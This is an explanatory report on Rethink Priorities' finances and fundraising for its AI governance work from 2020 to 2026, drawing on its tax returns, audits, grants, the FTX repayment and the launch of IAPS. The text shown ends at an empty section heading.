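# Rethink Priorities' finances and fundraising for AI governance work, 2020 to 2026

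## What Rethink Priorities is and how to read its accounts

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a US charity that researches how donors, charities and governments could do more good, and launches and hosts new projects. It works on animal welfare, global health and the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, among other causes. Much of its AI work has concerned governance, meaning the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use AI systems. In 2023 RP turned its AI governance team into a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It has also hosted outside groups such as Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Grants and donations supply roughly nine-tenths of RP's income. RP publishes its tax returns, audited accounts and a yearly fundraising appeal, so outsiders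 can follow much of its finances. But the appeals and the accounts count different things, and comparing them without adjusting for this gives errors of millions of dollars.

Peter Wildeford (Peter Hurford in the tax returns) and Marcus A. Davis founded RP in 2018, according to a Rethink Priorities post from November 2025. It began as a project inside another charity, Rethink Charity. It became independent in spring 2020, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, granted it tax-exempt status, according to Rethink Priorities' *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* for 2022. In those accounts, RP still described its research as mainly about the welfare of nonhuman animals. In its year-end post a year later, Rethink Priorities (2023) put 29% of the year's resources under animal welfare, 23% under AI and 16% under global health. The rest went to comparing causes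 with one another, to "existential security" (work on threats to humanity's survival) and to surveys.

### The tax return and the audit

Most US tax-exempt organisations must file Form 990 with the IRS every year. A charity with under $200,000 in revenue and under $500,000 in assets can file a shorter version, the 990-EZ, according to *Rethink Priorities*, a page in ProPublica's public database of returns. The full form gives revenue, spending, assets, debts, the pay of top staff, grants to other organisations, and the cost and a description of each of the charity's three largest programmes.

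Rethink Priorities' public tax return does not show who gave the money. Charities list large contributors on an attachment, Schedule B, but US law lets charities like RP withhold the names from the public. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 appeared without that schedule. Some donors can still be identified because foundations list their grants in their own returns. Grantable's *Rethink Priorities*, a compilation of such filings, includes a 2024 grant of $5,118,886 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with the purpose given as "Sciences". That foundation manages accounts for many separate donors, so its name on a grant does not necessarily show who decided to give. The stated purpose is also too broad to show whether the money was for AI policy or something else, such as work on shrimp.

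An outside auditor, the San Francisco firm Cook & Company, also checks RP's accounts. It examines evidence for a sample of the amounts and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. The firm gave a clean opinion in Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* for 2024, with the usual limits that its assurance is "reasonable" rather than absolute and that it offers no view on the quality of RP's internal controls. The totals match the tax return to the dollar, so they are not a separate estimate of RP's size. The report adds to the tax return mostly through its notes, which set out RP's accounting rules and what it is holding restricted money for.

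Cook & Company singled out two areas that call for a lot of judgement. The first is the year and category in which RP books each grant, which matters a great deal for 2023. The second is the division of costs between programmes, management and fundraising, which rests on managers' estimates of how staff spend their time. That division affects any calculation of what the AI work cost. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a copy of the programme descriptions in the 2023 return, shows $1.5M for IAPS, but this covers only programme costs. RP spent a further $3.59M on management and general costs that year, a quarter of its total spending, and the return does not divide that sum among the programmes.

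### Restricted and unrestricted money

A gift is restricted if the donor limits it to a stated purpose or period. RP can spend unrestricted money on anything within its mission. Both kinds normally count as revenue when the donor commits the money, but RP reports a restricted gift separately until it has spent the money as the donor asked or the period has ended. RP also splits its net assets, which are what it owns minus what it owes, into restricted and unrestricted.

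RP can have large net assets but little money it is free to spend as it chooses. At the end of 2023 it had net assets of $14.85M, slightly more than it had spent that year, but $13.87M of this was restricted. The remaining $0.98M would have covered less than a month of spending at that year's rate. Unrestricted net assets recovered to $4.66M by the end of 2024, though RP wrote in November 2025 that its main institutional funders typically do not give unrestricted money.

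A restricted grant for AI governance research can still pay RP's AI governance researchers. In a note to the 2024 accounts, RP's management treats funds earmarked for its own programmes as available for ordinary operations, but not funds earmarked for the projects it hosts. Funds for hosted projects made up $6.56M of the $10.41M in restricted net assets at the end of 2024. RP held $1.50M for AI governance and strategy in its own programmes.

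Restricting a gift may not change what a charity does. If RP responded to a gift for AI work by moving its own unrestricted money elsewhere, the donor would in effect have paid for something else. A reader raised this under the forum version of the 2023 post. Rethink Priorities (2023) answered that, under its plans at the time, such a shift would not happen for animal welfare or longtermist work (work aimed at the far future), but could happen in other areas. It offered to raise an area's budget by the size of the gift for any donor who was worried. Outsiders cannot check from the published accounts whether RP kept that promise.

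### Projects that RP hosts

In fiscal sponsorship, a charity receives money and employs staff for a project that has no charity status of its own. RP was once sponsored this way itself, and since July 2022 it has sponsored other projects through a programme called Special Projects. When RP invited applications in November 2023, it said that a project's founders keep their autonomy and make the decisions, while RP provides operational support and financial oversight and shares its tax-exempt status (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Fees for new projects typically start at 14%, according to RP's *Special projects* page.

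RP has more legal control over hosted projects than "autonomy" suggests, and that control determines how it accounts for them. Under the test in RP's 2024 audit, a project counts as one of RP's programmes if RP has "variance power", meaning legal ownership of the funds and the final say over their use. Donors or the project's own representatives can grant this power. All of the project's income and spending then goes into RP's totals, so a $1M grant meant for Apollo Research would raise RP's reported revenue by $1M, even though none of it would go to RP's own researchers. When a hosted project leaves with its remaining money, RP records the transfer as a grant, and so as an expense. RP's 2024 spending includes $3.53M of grants to other nonprofits, most of which were transfers of this kind.

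RP's figures also include staff of the organizations it hosts. According to Siviq, a site that republishes data from tax returns, the two best-paid people in RP's 2024 filing worked for Epoch and Apollo Research, and both earned more than RP's chief executive.

Form 990 has no question about whether an organisation acts as a fiscal sponsor, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise*, and many sponsors do not advertise that they do. RP names its hosted projects in its return, and its *Transparency* page notes that its charts of revenue and expenses include them. RP's fundraising posts mostly leave them out. For example, the November 2025 post gives a "core budget" of $7.5M for 2026 that excludes both Special Projects and IAPS, a far narrower measure than the $20.38M of spending in the 2024 accounts. RP told forum readers that it does not pass unrestricted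 donations on to hosted projects, so donors who want to support one must name it.

### Revenue, spending and net assets, 2020 to 2024

The figures below come from RP's Forms 990, through ProPublica's database for 2020 to 2023 and from the return itself for 2024. They include hosted projects where RP has variance power. Special Projects began in mid-2022, so the first two rows should cover almost entirely RP's own work.

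| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.17M | $0.49M | $1.68M |
| 2021 | $5.70M | $2.03M | $5.35M |
| 2022 | $12.76M | $7.73M | $10.38M |
| 2023 | $20.90M | $14.33M | $14.85M |
| 2024 | $20.60M | $20.38M | $15.07M |

Spending grew about 42-fold in four years, but 2020 is a poor base for comparison because RP spent the first months of that year inside Rethink Charity, whose accounts would have carried RP's costs until the handover. RP's tax returns are consistent with this. Its 990-EZ for 2019 shows no revenue, no spending and net assets of one dollar, although RP had existed since 2018. In the 2020 return, the two founders each drew about $34,000, compared with about $82,000 in 2021, which looks like pay for part of a year, though they may also have had a raise. Revenue for 2020, by contrast, could be overstated, because any money that Rethink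 Charity had been holding for RP and passed on that year would count as 2020 contributions even if donors had given it earlier.

The net assets column also doesn't add up between 2022 and 2023. RP ended 2022 with $10.38M and took in $6.57M more than it spent in 2023, which should have left $16.95M, but the return gives $14.85M. The $2.1M difference is an adjustment to the starting balance, which the 2024 audit lists as $8.28M at the beginning of 2023. The same audit shows that RP returned $1.7M to contributors in 2023 and $0.4M in 2024, which also totals $2.1M. The likely reason is a donor's bankruptcy, which RP disclosed in a note to its 2022 accounts.

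The table has no row for 2025. In May 2026, the latest return and audit on RP's Transparency page were still those for 2024. This fits RP's usual timing, as the auditor signed the 2024 accounts in August 2025 and RP signed the return that October.

### A worked example: the 2023 forecast and the 2023 return

In November 2023, Rethink Priorities forecast that it would spend about $11.4M and take in about $11.7M that year. The return shows spending of $14.33M, which is $2.9M above the forecast, and revenue of $20.90M, which is $9.2M above it. Forecasting errors that large would be surprising so late in the year, and the differences are mostly due to other causes.

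According to a footnote to the post, the forecasts exclude Special Projects spending, which the post elsewhere puts at $5.1M. Adding that to the forecast spending gives $16.5M, which is $2.2M more than the return shows, so hosted projects more than account for the gap in spending. The $5.1M is probably the source of the excess. In the 2023 return, as Impala reproduces it, the Special Projects programme cost only $3.4M, although RP's description beside that number gives direct costs of $5.1M "in 2023 alone". An early 2024 version of Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* page gives the same $5.1M as the total since the programme began in 2022.

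If the web page has the period right, the conflict largely disappears, because about $3.4M of the $5.1M would belong to 2023 and the rest to the second half of 2022. The 2024 return gives this reading some support. In that return, the programme's cost, less the grants it passed on, is $6.6M, close to the $6.4M of direct costs in RP's description, so the two measures normally track each other. But RP used the $5.1M as a 2023 figure both in the post and in a return to the IRS. Alternatively, RP may have counted some projects whose money never entered its books because it lacked variance power over them.

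The $3.4M figure is the better one to use here because it is part of the total in question. It brings the forecast to $14.8M, about $0.5M above actual spending. A 4% underspend on RP's own work would explain the difference. Some double counting might also explain it, because the post includes RP's five-person Special Projects team among RP's own staff, and the programme's $3.4M may also include their pay.

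Revenue also needs to be adjusted for timing. RP books an unconditional grant as revenue when the funder awards it, even if the cash arrives the following year. Funders owed RP $0.25M in promised contributions at the end of 2022 and $6.97M a year later. That $6.7M increase counted as 2023 revenue although RP had not yet received the cash, and its cash receipts from operations that year were $14.4M. The funders paid during 2024, so the balance owed was back to $0.25M by the end of that year, and cash receipts rose to $26.8M. Revenue in the table is nearly the same for 2023 and 2024 despite this difference in cash receipts.

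Promised grants therefore cover up to $6.7M of the $9.2M gap in revenue, leaving at least $2.5M for hosted projects to fill. If hosted projects raised only what they spent, they brought in $3.4M, or $5.1M on RP's other figure. Adding either amount to the full $6.7M gives a total $0.9M to $2.6M larger than the gap. Some overlap is almost certain, because a grant promised to a hosted project counts towards both amounts, and RP may already have included some of the promised money in its $11.7M forecast. The 2024 audit does not break down the $6.97M by funder or by project, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

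The post's forecast for assets matches the reported figures less closely. RP expected about $10.3M at the end of 2023 and reported $16.27M. Without promised grants, the reported figure is $9.3M, which is $1M below the forecast even though it includes cash that belonged to hosted projects. RP returned $1.7M to contributors during the year, which could explain the shortfall if the forecast had not allowed for it. RP did not publish how it calculated the forecast, so the cause of the shortfall and the period that the $5.1M covers remain unclear.

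## 2020 to 2022: the first AI governance grants and the bankruptcy of a funder

RP's founders started it with $12,500 of their own money as a six-month experiment, after their first request for funding failed. Rethink Priorities (2022) later recounted that in 2019 they worked mainly on animal welfare, where they thought good research was scarce. Longtermist research was a small part of their plans. At the end of 2019, Rethink Priorities (2019) put its funding gap through 2021 at $1.79M, including $337,000 for longtermism. In these appeals, a funding gap is RP's own estimate of how much more money its plans require, including a target reserve.

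In November 2020, Rethink Priorities (2020) announced that it had restarted its longtermist work with three hires. It planned to study nuclear war, forecasting, whether people can reliably influence the far future, and how to explain longtermism to the public. The planned topics did not include AI governance. The organization also wrote that it depended too heavily on EA Funds for growth outside animal welfare. EA Funds pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

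That post also supports the view that much of RP's 2020 spending was recorded in Rethink Charity's accounts. RP reported spending about $833,000 that year and said it became legally independent in July. Half a year at that rate would cost about $417,000, fairly close to the $485,215 on its tax return.

The next two appeals describe a much larger organisation:

| Post | Staff | Spending that year | Staff time on longtermism | Longtermism gap | Total gap | Reserve target |
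|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 16 | $0.83M | 8% | $0.50M | $1.57M | 12 months |
| November 2021 | 28 | $2.1M | 23% | $1.41M | $5.44M | 12 months |
| November 2022 | 58 | $7.5M | 36% | $3.4M | $12.7M | 18 months |

Each funding gap is measured through the end of the following year. RP gave several scenarios in 2022, and the table uses the one in which staff numbers stay the same. The 2022 spending figure includes hosted projects, but the funding gaps do not. The 23% for 2021 is approximate because the shares for that year in Rethink Priorities (2021) add up to 109%.

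The longtermism department grew from three people to 19 during 2022, counting fellows and temporary contractors. Twelve worked on AI governance and strategy. The other seven formed a General Longtermism team, which looked for large projects that might reduce threats to humanity's survival.

### Open Philanthropy's contract and grant

RP began building its AI governance team in 2021 at the request of what it called key stakeholders in effective altruism. The US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was almost certainly one of them, since RP wrote in November 2021 that the team would work on projects "on behalf of Open Philanthropy".

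In July 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a $612,185 contract for research on AI governance that it hoped would inform its grantmaking on AI policy. It does not usually publish its contracts but published this one. It revised the amount in March 2022, so the original sum may have been different.

In March 2022, Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $2,728,319 over two years to expand the research. That is about $1.36M a year, or two-thirds of RP's total spending in 2021. RP estimated at the time that a new researcher cost about $130,000 a year including overheads, so the grant could pay for about ten.

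When RP sells research under a contract, it records the fee as revenue when it delivers the agreed work, and until then it lists any advance payment as a liability. It records an unconditional grant as revenue in full at the start, even if the work will take two years.

Rethink Priorities' accounts record the $612,185 AI contract under customer fees, not restricted grants. The organization earned only $81,599 in fees from all its customers in 2021, so it can have counted little of the contract as revenue that year. But customers paid it $1.10M in cash, and at the end of the year it held $1.02M for work it had not yet delivered. Some of that $1.02M was probably for the AI contract, though the accounts do not name customers. Fees rose to $1.24M in 2022.

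The contract also gave Open Philanthropy a more direct claim on the team's work than a grant would have. By late 2022 the arrangement was looser, and RP planned to set the team's priorities based on its own views and those of Open Philanthropy and other stakeholders. The two organisations remained close. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the 2021 contract at Open Philanthropy, helped RP design a survey of experts on what AI governance should aim for. Across all its causes, RP did about a third of its roughly 60 research projects in 2022 on commission, with Open Philanthropy as the main client.

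Rethink Priorities saw two risks in relying on so few funders. It would have to find money quickly if one withdrew, and its research might achieve little if the same funder ignored the results.

### Other early funders

There is little evidence about other funders of the AI team. In 2021 RP credited EA Funds and Open Philanthropy with trusting it to start new lines of work, and gave AI governance as an example of a new department. Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant data, lists a grant to RP for "General support of AI Strategy Team". It also lists $57,000 in general support in July 2020, before the AI team existed.

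RP said in 2021 that large funders often covered only 25–50% of its needs in an area. When a reader asked whether this range applied to each funder or to all of them combined, an RP researcher guessed that the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of EA Funds, might pay up to 25% of the longtermism team's costs and Open Philanthropy 50%, but warned that this impression could be well out of date. RP then explained that the range referred to several applications for which a major funder had given a quarter or half of the amount requested. The percentages therefore don't show who paid for the AI team.

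### Why RP reported a gap while holding over a year's money

The funding gaps in RP's appeals could cover more than the coming year's budget. In 2021 a reader pointed out that RP said it could use another $5.34M for longtermism in its most ambitious plan, which budgeted only $2.5M for that department in 2022. RP replied that it wanted to raise the money by the end of 2022 and spend it over two years.

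According to RP's 2022 figures, the longtermism department needed another $0.7M to have 18 months of reserves at the end of 2022, and $3.4M to have the same reserves a year later, assuming no growth in staff. The $2.7M difference is roughly what the department would cost in 2023. Eighteen months at that rate comes to about $4.05M, and subtracting the $0.7M gap suggests that RP already had about $3.35M for longtermism, or 15 months of costs.

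RP itself wrote in a footnote that a lack of money had not notably constrained the department in 2022. Longtermism also had a smaller funding gap than animal welfare ($0.7M against $1.4M) despite similar spending, because RP had built up more restricted grants for it. The March 2022 grant alone was almost twice the $1.41M that RP had sought for all its longtermist research four months earlier.

RP wanted to expand. If it more than doubled in size over two years, its longtermism funding gap through 2023 would rise to $8.6M. None of these figures counted income that RP expected but had not yet received, and RP warned that the renewal of a major grant could cut an area's gap by $1M or more.

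### Restricted money at the end of 2022

Rethink Priorities held $7.62M in restricted funds at the end of 2022. The largest amount was $2,728,814 for "artificial intelligence and related topics", followed by $2,039,309 for longtermism and $1,708,590 for animal welfare. Smaller sums were for insect welfare, surveys and Condor Camp, a retreat that introduced Brazilian students to longtermism.

The AI balance is only $495 more than Open Philanthropy's March 2022 grant, but it combines restricted money for AI from all donors, so it does not show whether RP had spent any of the grant after nine months. RP could have left the grant untouched by charging the team's costs to other money first, or it could have spent part of the grant and received other gifts that brought the total back up. It used $6.3M of restricted money during 2022 and did not publish a breakdown by cause.

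By a rough estimate, the AI governance team needed more money than the 2021 contract provided. Linch Zhang, who managed the General Longtermism team, wrote in a December review that his team had spent about $721,000 from January to November (Rethink Priorities, 2022). RP also wrote that its spending by department closely followed staff time, which would put the whole longtermism department at $2.1M to $2.7M, depending on how much of RP's total went to hosted projects. After the General Longtermism team's share, that leaves roughly $1.3M to $1.9M for AI governance. Even if RP earned the contract's full $612,185 in 2022, at least $0.7M must have come from the March grant, other donors or RP's unrestricted funds.

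Some of the AI balance may also have belonged to Epoch, which RP began to host in 2022. The 2024 accounts list restricted money for hosted projects separately, but the 2022 accounts do not. The AI and longtermism balances total $4.77M, about $1.4M more than the $3.35M implied by RP's appeal five weeks before the end of the year. Money for Epoch could explain part of this difference, because the appeal left out hosted projects. A late grant could also explain it.

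### The bankrupt donor

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. It had been a major funder of effective altruism, partly through its Future Fund, which made longtermist grants. Wildeford, Davis and colleagues wrote that month in *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* that RP's lawyers were looking into possible clawbacks of donations from "FTX-related sources". In a clawback, the managers of a bankruptcy recover money that the failed company paid out before it collapsed, to repay its creditors.

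In August 2022, before FTX collapsed, RP ran an exercise on what it would do if FTX's money disappeared, because the funding was important to RP and cryptocurrency projects often fail. After the collapse, RP said it was financially stable and planned no layoffs or pay cuts. It mostly paused further hiring for General Longtermism, Special Projects and surveys, whose strategies had partly assumed FTX funding. Wildeford and colleagues did not list AI governance among the affected teams.

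The General Longtermism team was much more exposed, since RP had set it up largely to work with the Future Fund. RP reported that the team had enough money from other sources to last through 2023, but its original plan no longer made much sense. Zhang estimated that the funds available to effective altruism had fallen by about three-quarters during 2022, because of FTX's collapse and a drop in technology shares. One option Zhang considered was merging the team into AI governance.

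Rethink Priorities' (RP's) auditor signed the 2022 accounts in July 2023. In a note on risks, RP disclosed that it had received contributions "directly and indirectly" from an entity that had since gone bankrupt. Management and the board had consulted lawyers and did not think RP was at significant risk of having to return the money. Nobody acting for the bankruptcy court, the government or the entity had contacted RP about a clawback. RP therefore kept the full amount in its net assets.

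RP nevertheless returned $2.1M to contributors ($1.7M in 2023 and $0.4M in 2024), and it lowered its opening balance for 2023 by the same amount. It listed a $400,000 debt under "other liabilities" at the end of 2023, which matches the second payment, so it had already accepted by then that it would have to pay. Because RP took the whole loss out of its opening balance, the loss does not appear as an expense in 2023 or 2024. The loss equaled a fifth of RP's net assets at the end of 2022.

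Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 accounts name the bankrupt entity. It was very likely FTX, because RP had said publicly that it received FTX-related money and was taking legal advice on clawbacks. It is less certain that all of the $2.1M went to the FTX estate. The 2024 accounts refer only to "contributors", which could include another donor who asked for unspent money back. Any explanation would belong in the notes to the 2023 accounts, because that year's opening balance changed.

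The timing and type of payment do fit what happened to other charities. According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate collected about $70M from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, and FTX's lawyers pursued the largest donations first. That order could explain why RP had heard nothing by July 2023. The charity group Effective Ventures repaid $26.8M, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate*.

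The charity evaluator GiveWell had received FTX money indirectly, through a $1.5M grant from another charity. It had already directed the money to the charities it recommends, so when it agreed to return $625,000 in May 2024, it had to use its unrestricted funds. RP may have faced the same problem with any FTX money it had already spent. RP's unrestricted net assets fell from $2.75M to $0.98M during 2023, though the published figures do not show how much of that drop came from the repayments.

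## 2023 and 2024: the launch of IAPS and the public appeals for money

RP's AI governance department stayed about the same size after FTX collapsed. It had 11 staff in June 2023, compared with 12 people in late 2022, when RP's count included fellows and contractors. By mid-November, RP had relaunched the department as IAPS, a think tank. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* described its aim as reducing the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. IAPS had teams working on AI regulation, on "compute governance" (controls on the chips and data centres that AI needs), and on China and international agreements.

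The launch did not make IAPS financially independent. IAPS describes itself as fiscally sponsored by RP, which provides operations support and whose board oversees it. It takes no money from for-profit organisations or any source it thinks might compromise its independence. The first rule excludes AI companies, whose conduct IAPS studies, but does not limit how much can come from a single foundation. The rule changed little, because the department had already relied entirely on foundations and individual donors.

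In March 2024 a reader noticed that RP's website no longer listed anyone under AI governance or existential security, and asked whether unrestricted donations still supported that work. Wildeford replied in May, in a comment on the forum version of RP's 2023 strategy post, that the staff of both teams were now working "under a new banner". RP's remaining in-house work on AI was in its Worldview Investigations team, which compares causes and ethical assumptions and could be supported by unrestricted gifts. Wildeford seems to have counted the relaunched teams with Special Projects, which received no unrestricted gifts, so a donor who wanted to support IAPS probably had to earmark the gift for it.

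### What RP spent in 2023 and what it wanted to raise

In the strategy post, RP put AI at 23% of its 2023 resources (about $2.6M of the $11.4M it forecast spending) and existential security at 10% (about $1.1M). Both amounts almost certainly include a portion of RP's operations costs, because the shares for all departments add up to 98%, which leaves too little to cover the 19 of RP's 70 full-time-equivalent staff who worked on operations and communications. RP confirmed in a footnote that it had spread operations costs across departments in its funding goals.

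The existential security team, formerly General Longtermism, spent 2023 researching about 20 possible projects and looking for outside founders to run them. By November RP had given up on outside founders and planned to run projects itself.

Rethink Priorities estimated that it was several hundred thousand dollars short of what its 2024 plans required. The $12.7M gap it reported a year earlier is not comparable, because RP had included 18 months of reserves and had not subtracted expected grants. In 2023 RP lowered the reserve target to 12 months and published goals only for money from funders other than Open Philanthropy.

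Those goals ran from about $500,000 to $1.4M through the end of 2024, for growth of roughly 7.5% or 15% in the first year. RP called them totals, which seems inconsistent with its fundraising appeal later that month. In that appeal, Rethink Priorities (2023) gave goals of $300,000 to $700,000 "within each area", citing the same strategy report. RP listed six areas, so even if five needed only $300,000 and one needed $700,000, the total would be $2.2M.

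One explanation is that both ranges are for single areas and that the lower one excludes growth. The AI goal would then have been between $300,000 and $700,000 without growth, and RP's overall goal would have been several million dollars. RP preferred to call these amounts goals rather than gaps because it was still negotiating renewals with Open Philanthropy and waiting for answers to other large applications.

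### The case for money from individuals

Wildeford wrote the appeal for an annual fundraising week on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He called it "a fight for RP to survive the way I want it to", meaning as an intellectually independent organisation that served the whole effective altruism community. The target was at least $110,000 from people giving less than $100,000 each, of which RP already had about $25,000.

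Wildeford said fundraising had been hard in 2023. RP had expected to lose FTX's money but had underestimated how much other funders would cut back at the same time. Open Philanthropy had also reduced its planned spending on global health and animal welfare.

In arguing for independence, he said that large funders often wanted to see that a line of research worked before supporting it, so RP used unrestricted gifts to try new ideas. Some research was modestly useful to many groups but not valuable enough for any one of them to commission. RP also sometimes disagreed with its funders about what mattered most, and thought it might be right. Without more unrestricted money, it expected to do more private work for clients. The public already could not see a little over half of its research, because clients wanted it kept confidential or RP lacked the time to prepare it for publication.

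US tax law gave RP another reason to want many donors. Organisations like RP generally have to show broad public support, measured over five years, to keep their status as public charities. Gifts from one private donor count towards this only up to 2% of the charity's total support.

For AI governance, RP's main request was $114,000 to train one more policy researcher, including $69,000 for salary, $21,000 for operations, and the rest for taxes, benefits, travel and training. Wildeford wrote that outside money would help preserve intellectual independence, which he called "crucial for a think tank". The $114,000 was for a fairly junior researcher and did not include a manager's time. In the comments, RP put the full cost of an additional researcher at about $174,000 a year, including $28,000 for management.

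RP also asked for $15,000 to write up what it had learned from its attempt to start existential security projects, and $40,000 to test how the public responds to different arguments about AI risk.

The independence argument was weaker for AI governance than for RP's other work, because individual donors paid for very little of it. RP told a reader that institutions had funded all of its AI and existential security work in 2023. Individual donors had paid for three surveys about AI, but a different department ran those. They had also covered more than 90% of the costs of the surveys and Worldview Investigations departments.

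Unrestricted donations would not have done much to change this either. When the same reader asked how RP would use them, RP gave a provisional ranking that covered roughly the first $930,000. The write-up on existential security was in the first group and the tests of AI messages were in the second, but the AI policy researcher was not on the list. A donor who wanted to make the AI team less dependent on foundations would have had to restrict the gift to that team.

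### Readers' doubts about RP's independence

The most detailed challenge came from a prospective donor who worried that RP was too dependent on Open Philanthropy to publish findings that might upset it. The donor asked for a public policy protecting researchers' freedom to publish, and for examples of RP going against a funder's wishes. The donor had also noticed that the appeal described some of RP's most innovative research as having had no institutional support, although Open Philanthropy said it had funded part of that research. Davis had by then clarified that Open Philanthropy paid for about half of RP's research on comparing the welfare of different species, and about a tenth of a later series on comparing causes.

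RP replied that none of its contracts let a client veto what it published, and that it had turned down clients who only wanted their existing views confirmed. It knew of no case where an institutional client had opposed something it wanted to publish. Its largest client had supplied about 47% of its 2023 income, and RP expected that share to be between 40% and 60% in 2024. RP did not name the client, but its strategy post had identified Open Philanthropy as its largest funder. RP thought some version of itself would survive losing this client.

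A former researcher then described a case that the reply had not covered. Open Philanthropy, one of RP's main funders for wild animal welfare, had asked for the researcher's opinion on a grant in that field. The researcher recommended the grant by email but added that the field was not very promising and should not employ many researchers. According to the researcher, RP later gave this email as one of its reasons, though not the main one, for asking them to resign, and they had already planned to leave within three months.

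Davis answered that neither the email nor the disagreement about wild animals had caused the resignation. RP had declined to publish the researcher's sceptical articles under its own name because its leaders did not find the reasoning convincing, and Open Philanthropy had played no part in that decision. The researcher confirmed that Davis had commented usefully on the drafts and allowed work on them during paid hours.

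But Davis also said that RP's leaders expected to know beforehand roughly what a researcher planned to tell a main funder if the message implied that the funder should sharply cut a department's funding. They wanted to be prepared, and to prevent one person's opinion from being mistaken for RP's position.

The former researcher objected that nobody would have needed to warn management before praising the field, so funders would hear more good news than bad. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, who sometimes acts as a funder himself, had assumed that he could ask RP's researchers for their views without their managers knowing. He called the policy "a very substantial tax on sharing information with funders". RP replied that an organisation of about 70 people needed rules that Lightcone, with about seven, did not. Another commenter suggested that RP publish the policy, so that funders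 would know when it might have affected what they heard.

This exchange is better evidence about private advice than about published research. It includes no example of Open Philanthropy asking RP to change or suppress a finding. Another former employee, from the global health team, reported never feeling pushed towards a conclusion but was less sure whether clients' assumptions influenced which questions RP studied. The dispute was about animals, but Davis said the policy applied to RP's researchers in general. It matters for AI governance because Open Philanthropy used RP's research to inform its grants in that field.

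More donations from individuals would have helped only a little. The $110,000 target was about 1% of RP's forecast spending for 2023. Even if RP had raised the whole amount, its largest client would still have provided nearly half its income.

### How RP could be short of money with $14.85M in net assets

RP finished 2023 with $14.85M in net assets, but only $978,336 of that was unrestricted. Many of the projects in the appeal, such as publishing old reports and surveying the effective altruism community, had no institutional funder willing to cover their full cost. RP could not use a restricted grant for AI or animal research to pay for them.

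The total included $9.18M that RP held in cash and savings and $6.97M in promised grants that funders had not yet paid. Some of the money belonged to hosted projects, which the appeal did not cover.

The reserve target accounts for much of the rest. Twelve months of RP's own work cost about $11.4M, more than the $10.3M in assets that RP expected to hold at the end of 2023. RP could therefore report a shortfall even though it was unlikely to run out of money in 2024. Wildeford's warning was mostly about losing the freedom to choose projects, and RP's low unrestricted balance supports that concern.

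RP's unrestricted net assets grew by $3.68M in 2024, while its total net assets rose by $0.22M. It still had about the same amount of money at the end of the year, but it was free to decide how to spend much more of it. The $110,000 it sought from smaller donors could account for only about 3% of the growth in unrestricted net assets.

### Grants for AI governance from 2023

Open Philanthropy continued to pay for much of the AI work. It made these grants in 2023 and 2024:

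| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $154,801 | Research on hardware security |
| January 2024 | $2,916,898 | General support for IAPS |
| April 2024 | $828,049 | General support for IAPS |
| 2024 | $2.1M | General support for several RP programmes, including IAPS |

Open Philanthropy described the January grant as money for salaries and other operating costs, including training for researchers, and described the April grant the same way (Open Philanthropy, 2024). "General support" here means IAPS could choose its own projects. In RP's accounts the money would still count as restricted, because RP could not spend it on animals or global health.

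The January grant came about two months after the appeal and was probably one of the renewals RP had been negotiating. It was slightly larger than the $2.73M Open Philanthropy had granted for AI governance research in March 2022, and 26 times what RP was asking smaller donors for. The two IAPS grants totaled $3.74M. Some of Open Philanthropy's $2.1M grant may also have been for IAPS, but the grant total does not show how much.

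### AI spending in the tax returns

Rethink Priorities reported spending about $1.5M on IAPS in its 2023 return, according to Impala. It reported $2,289,390 in its 2024 return, about 50% more. The 2024 money paid for research on chips, security and international policy, and for a fellowship that trained 13 people in AI policy.

These amounts are lower than the $2.6M implied by the 23% share in the strategy post, mainly because RP spread its operations costs across departments in the post, while its tax returns list management and general costs separately ($3.59M in 2023 and $3.90M in 2024). Adding part of those costs to the IAPS line makes the figures more comparable, though the result depends on how much of the management work was for hosted projects.

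| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS line in the tax return | $1.5M | $2.3M |
| Estimate if all programmes, hosted ones included, share management costs | $2.0M | $3.0M |
| Estimate if only RP's own programmes share them | $2.2M | $3.6M |
| RP's 23% share of forecast spending | $2.6M | – |

Both estimates divide management costs in proportion to spending on each programme and on fundraising, excluding grants that hosted projects passed on or took with them. The estimates are slightly too low because they exclude any IAPS share of RP's fundraising costs, which totalled $0.56M in 2024. This omission, and RP spending less on its own work in 2023 than it had forecast, could account for most of the remaining difference from $2.6M.

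On either estimate, spending on IAPS grew by 50% or more in 2024, while RP's spending outside Special Projects stayed near $11M. Some of that growth may only reflect the reorganisation. RP spent about $1.1M on existential security in 2023 but reported no separate programme for it in 2024, and Wildeford had said that its staff were also working under a new name. If many of them joined IAPS, its 2024 spending should be compared with the two departments' combined $3.8M in 2023, and spending may not have grown at all.

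Open Philanthropy's two IAPS grants were larger than the institute's direct costs for 2024, but they were probably not its only funding. Including management costs, IAPS spent an estimated $3.0M to $3.6M, and RP still held $1,504,359 restricted to AI governance and strategy at the end of the year. Together, those sums exceed the two grants by $0.7M to $1.4M. The difference could have come from money left over from 2023, the $2.1M general grant, other donors or RP's unrestricted funds.

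Very little of IAPS's income came from paid research. It earned $74,441 in fees in 2024, so it no longer depended on contracts as the AI team had in 2021. RP had contracts worth $357,351 that year with the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models. RP had to disclose them because an unpaid member of its board worked at the institute. Other parts of RP or the projects it hosted probably did most of that work, since the contracts were worth almost five times IAPS's total fees.

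## 2024 to 2026: Epoch's departure, the status of IAPS and what RP raises money for now

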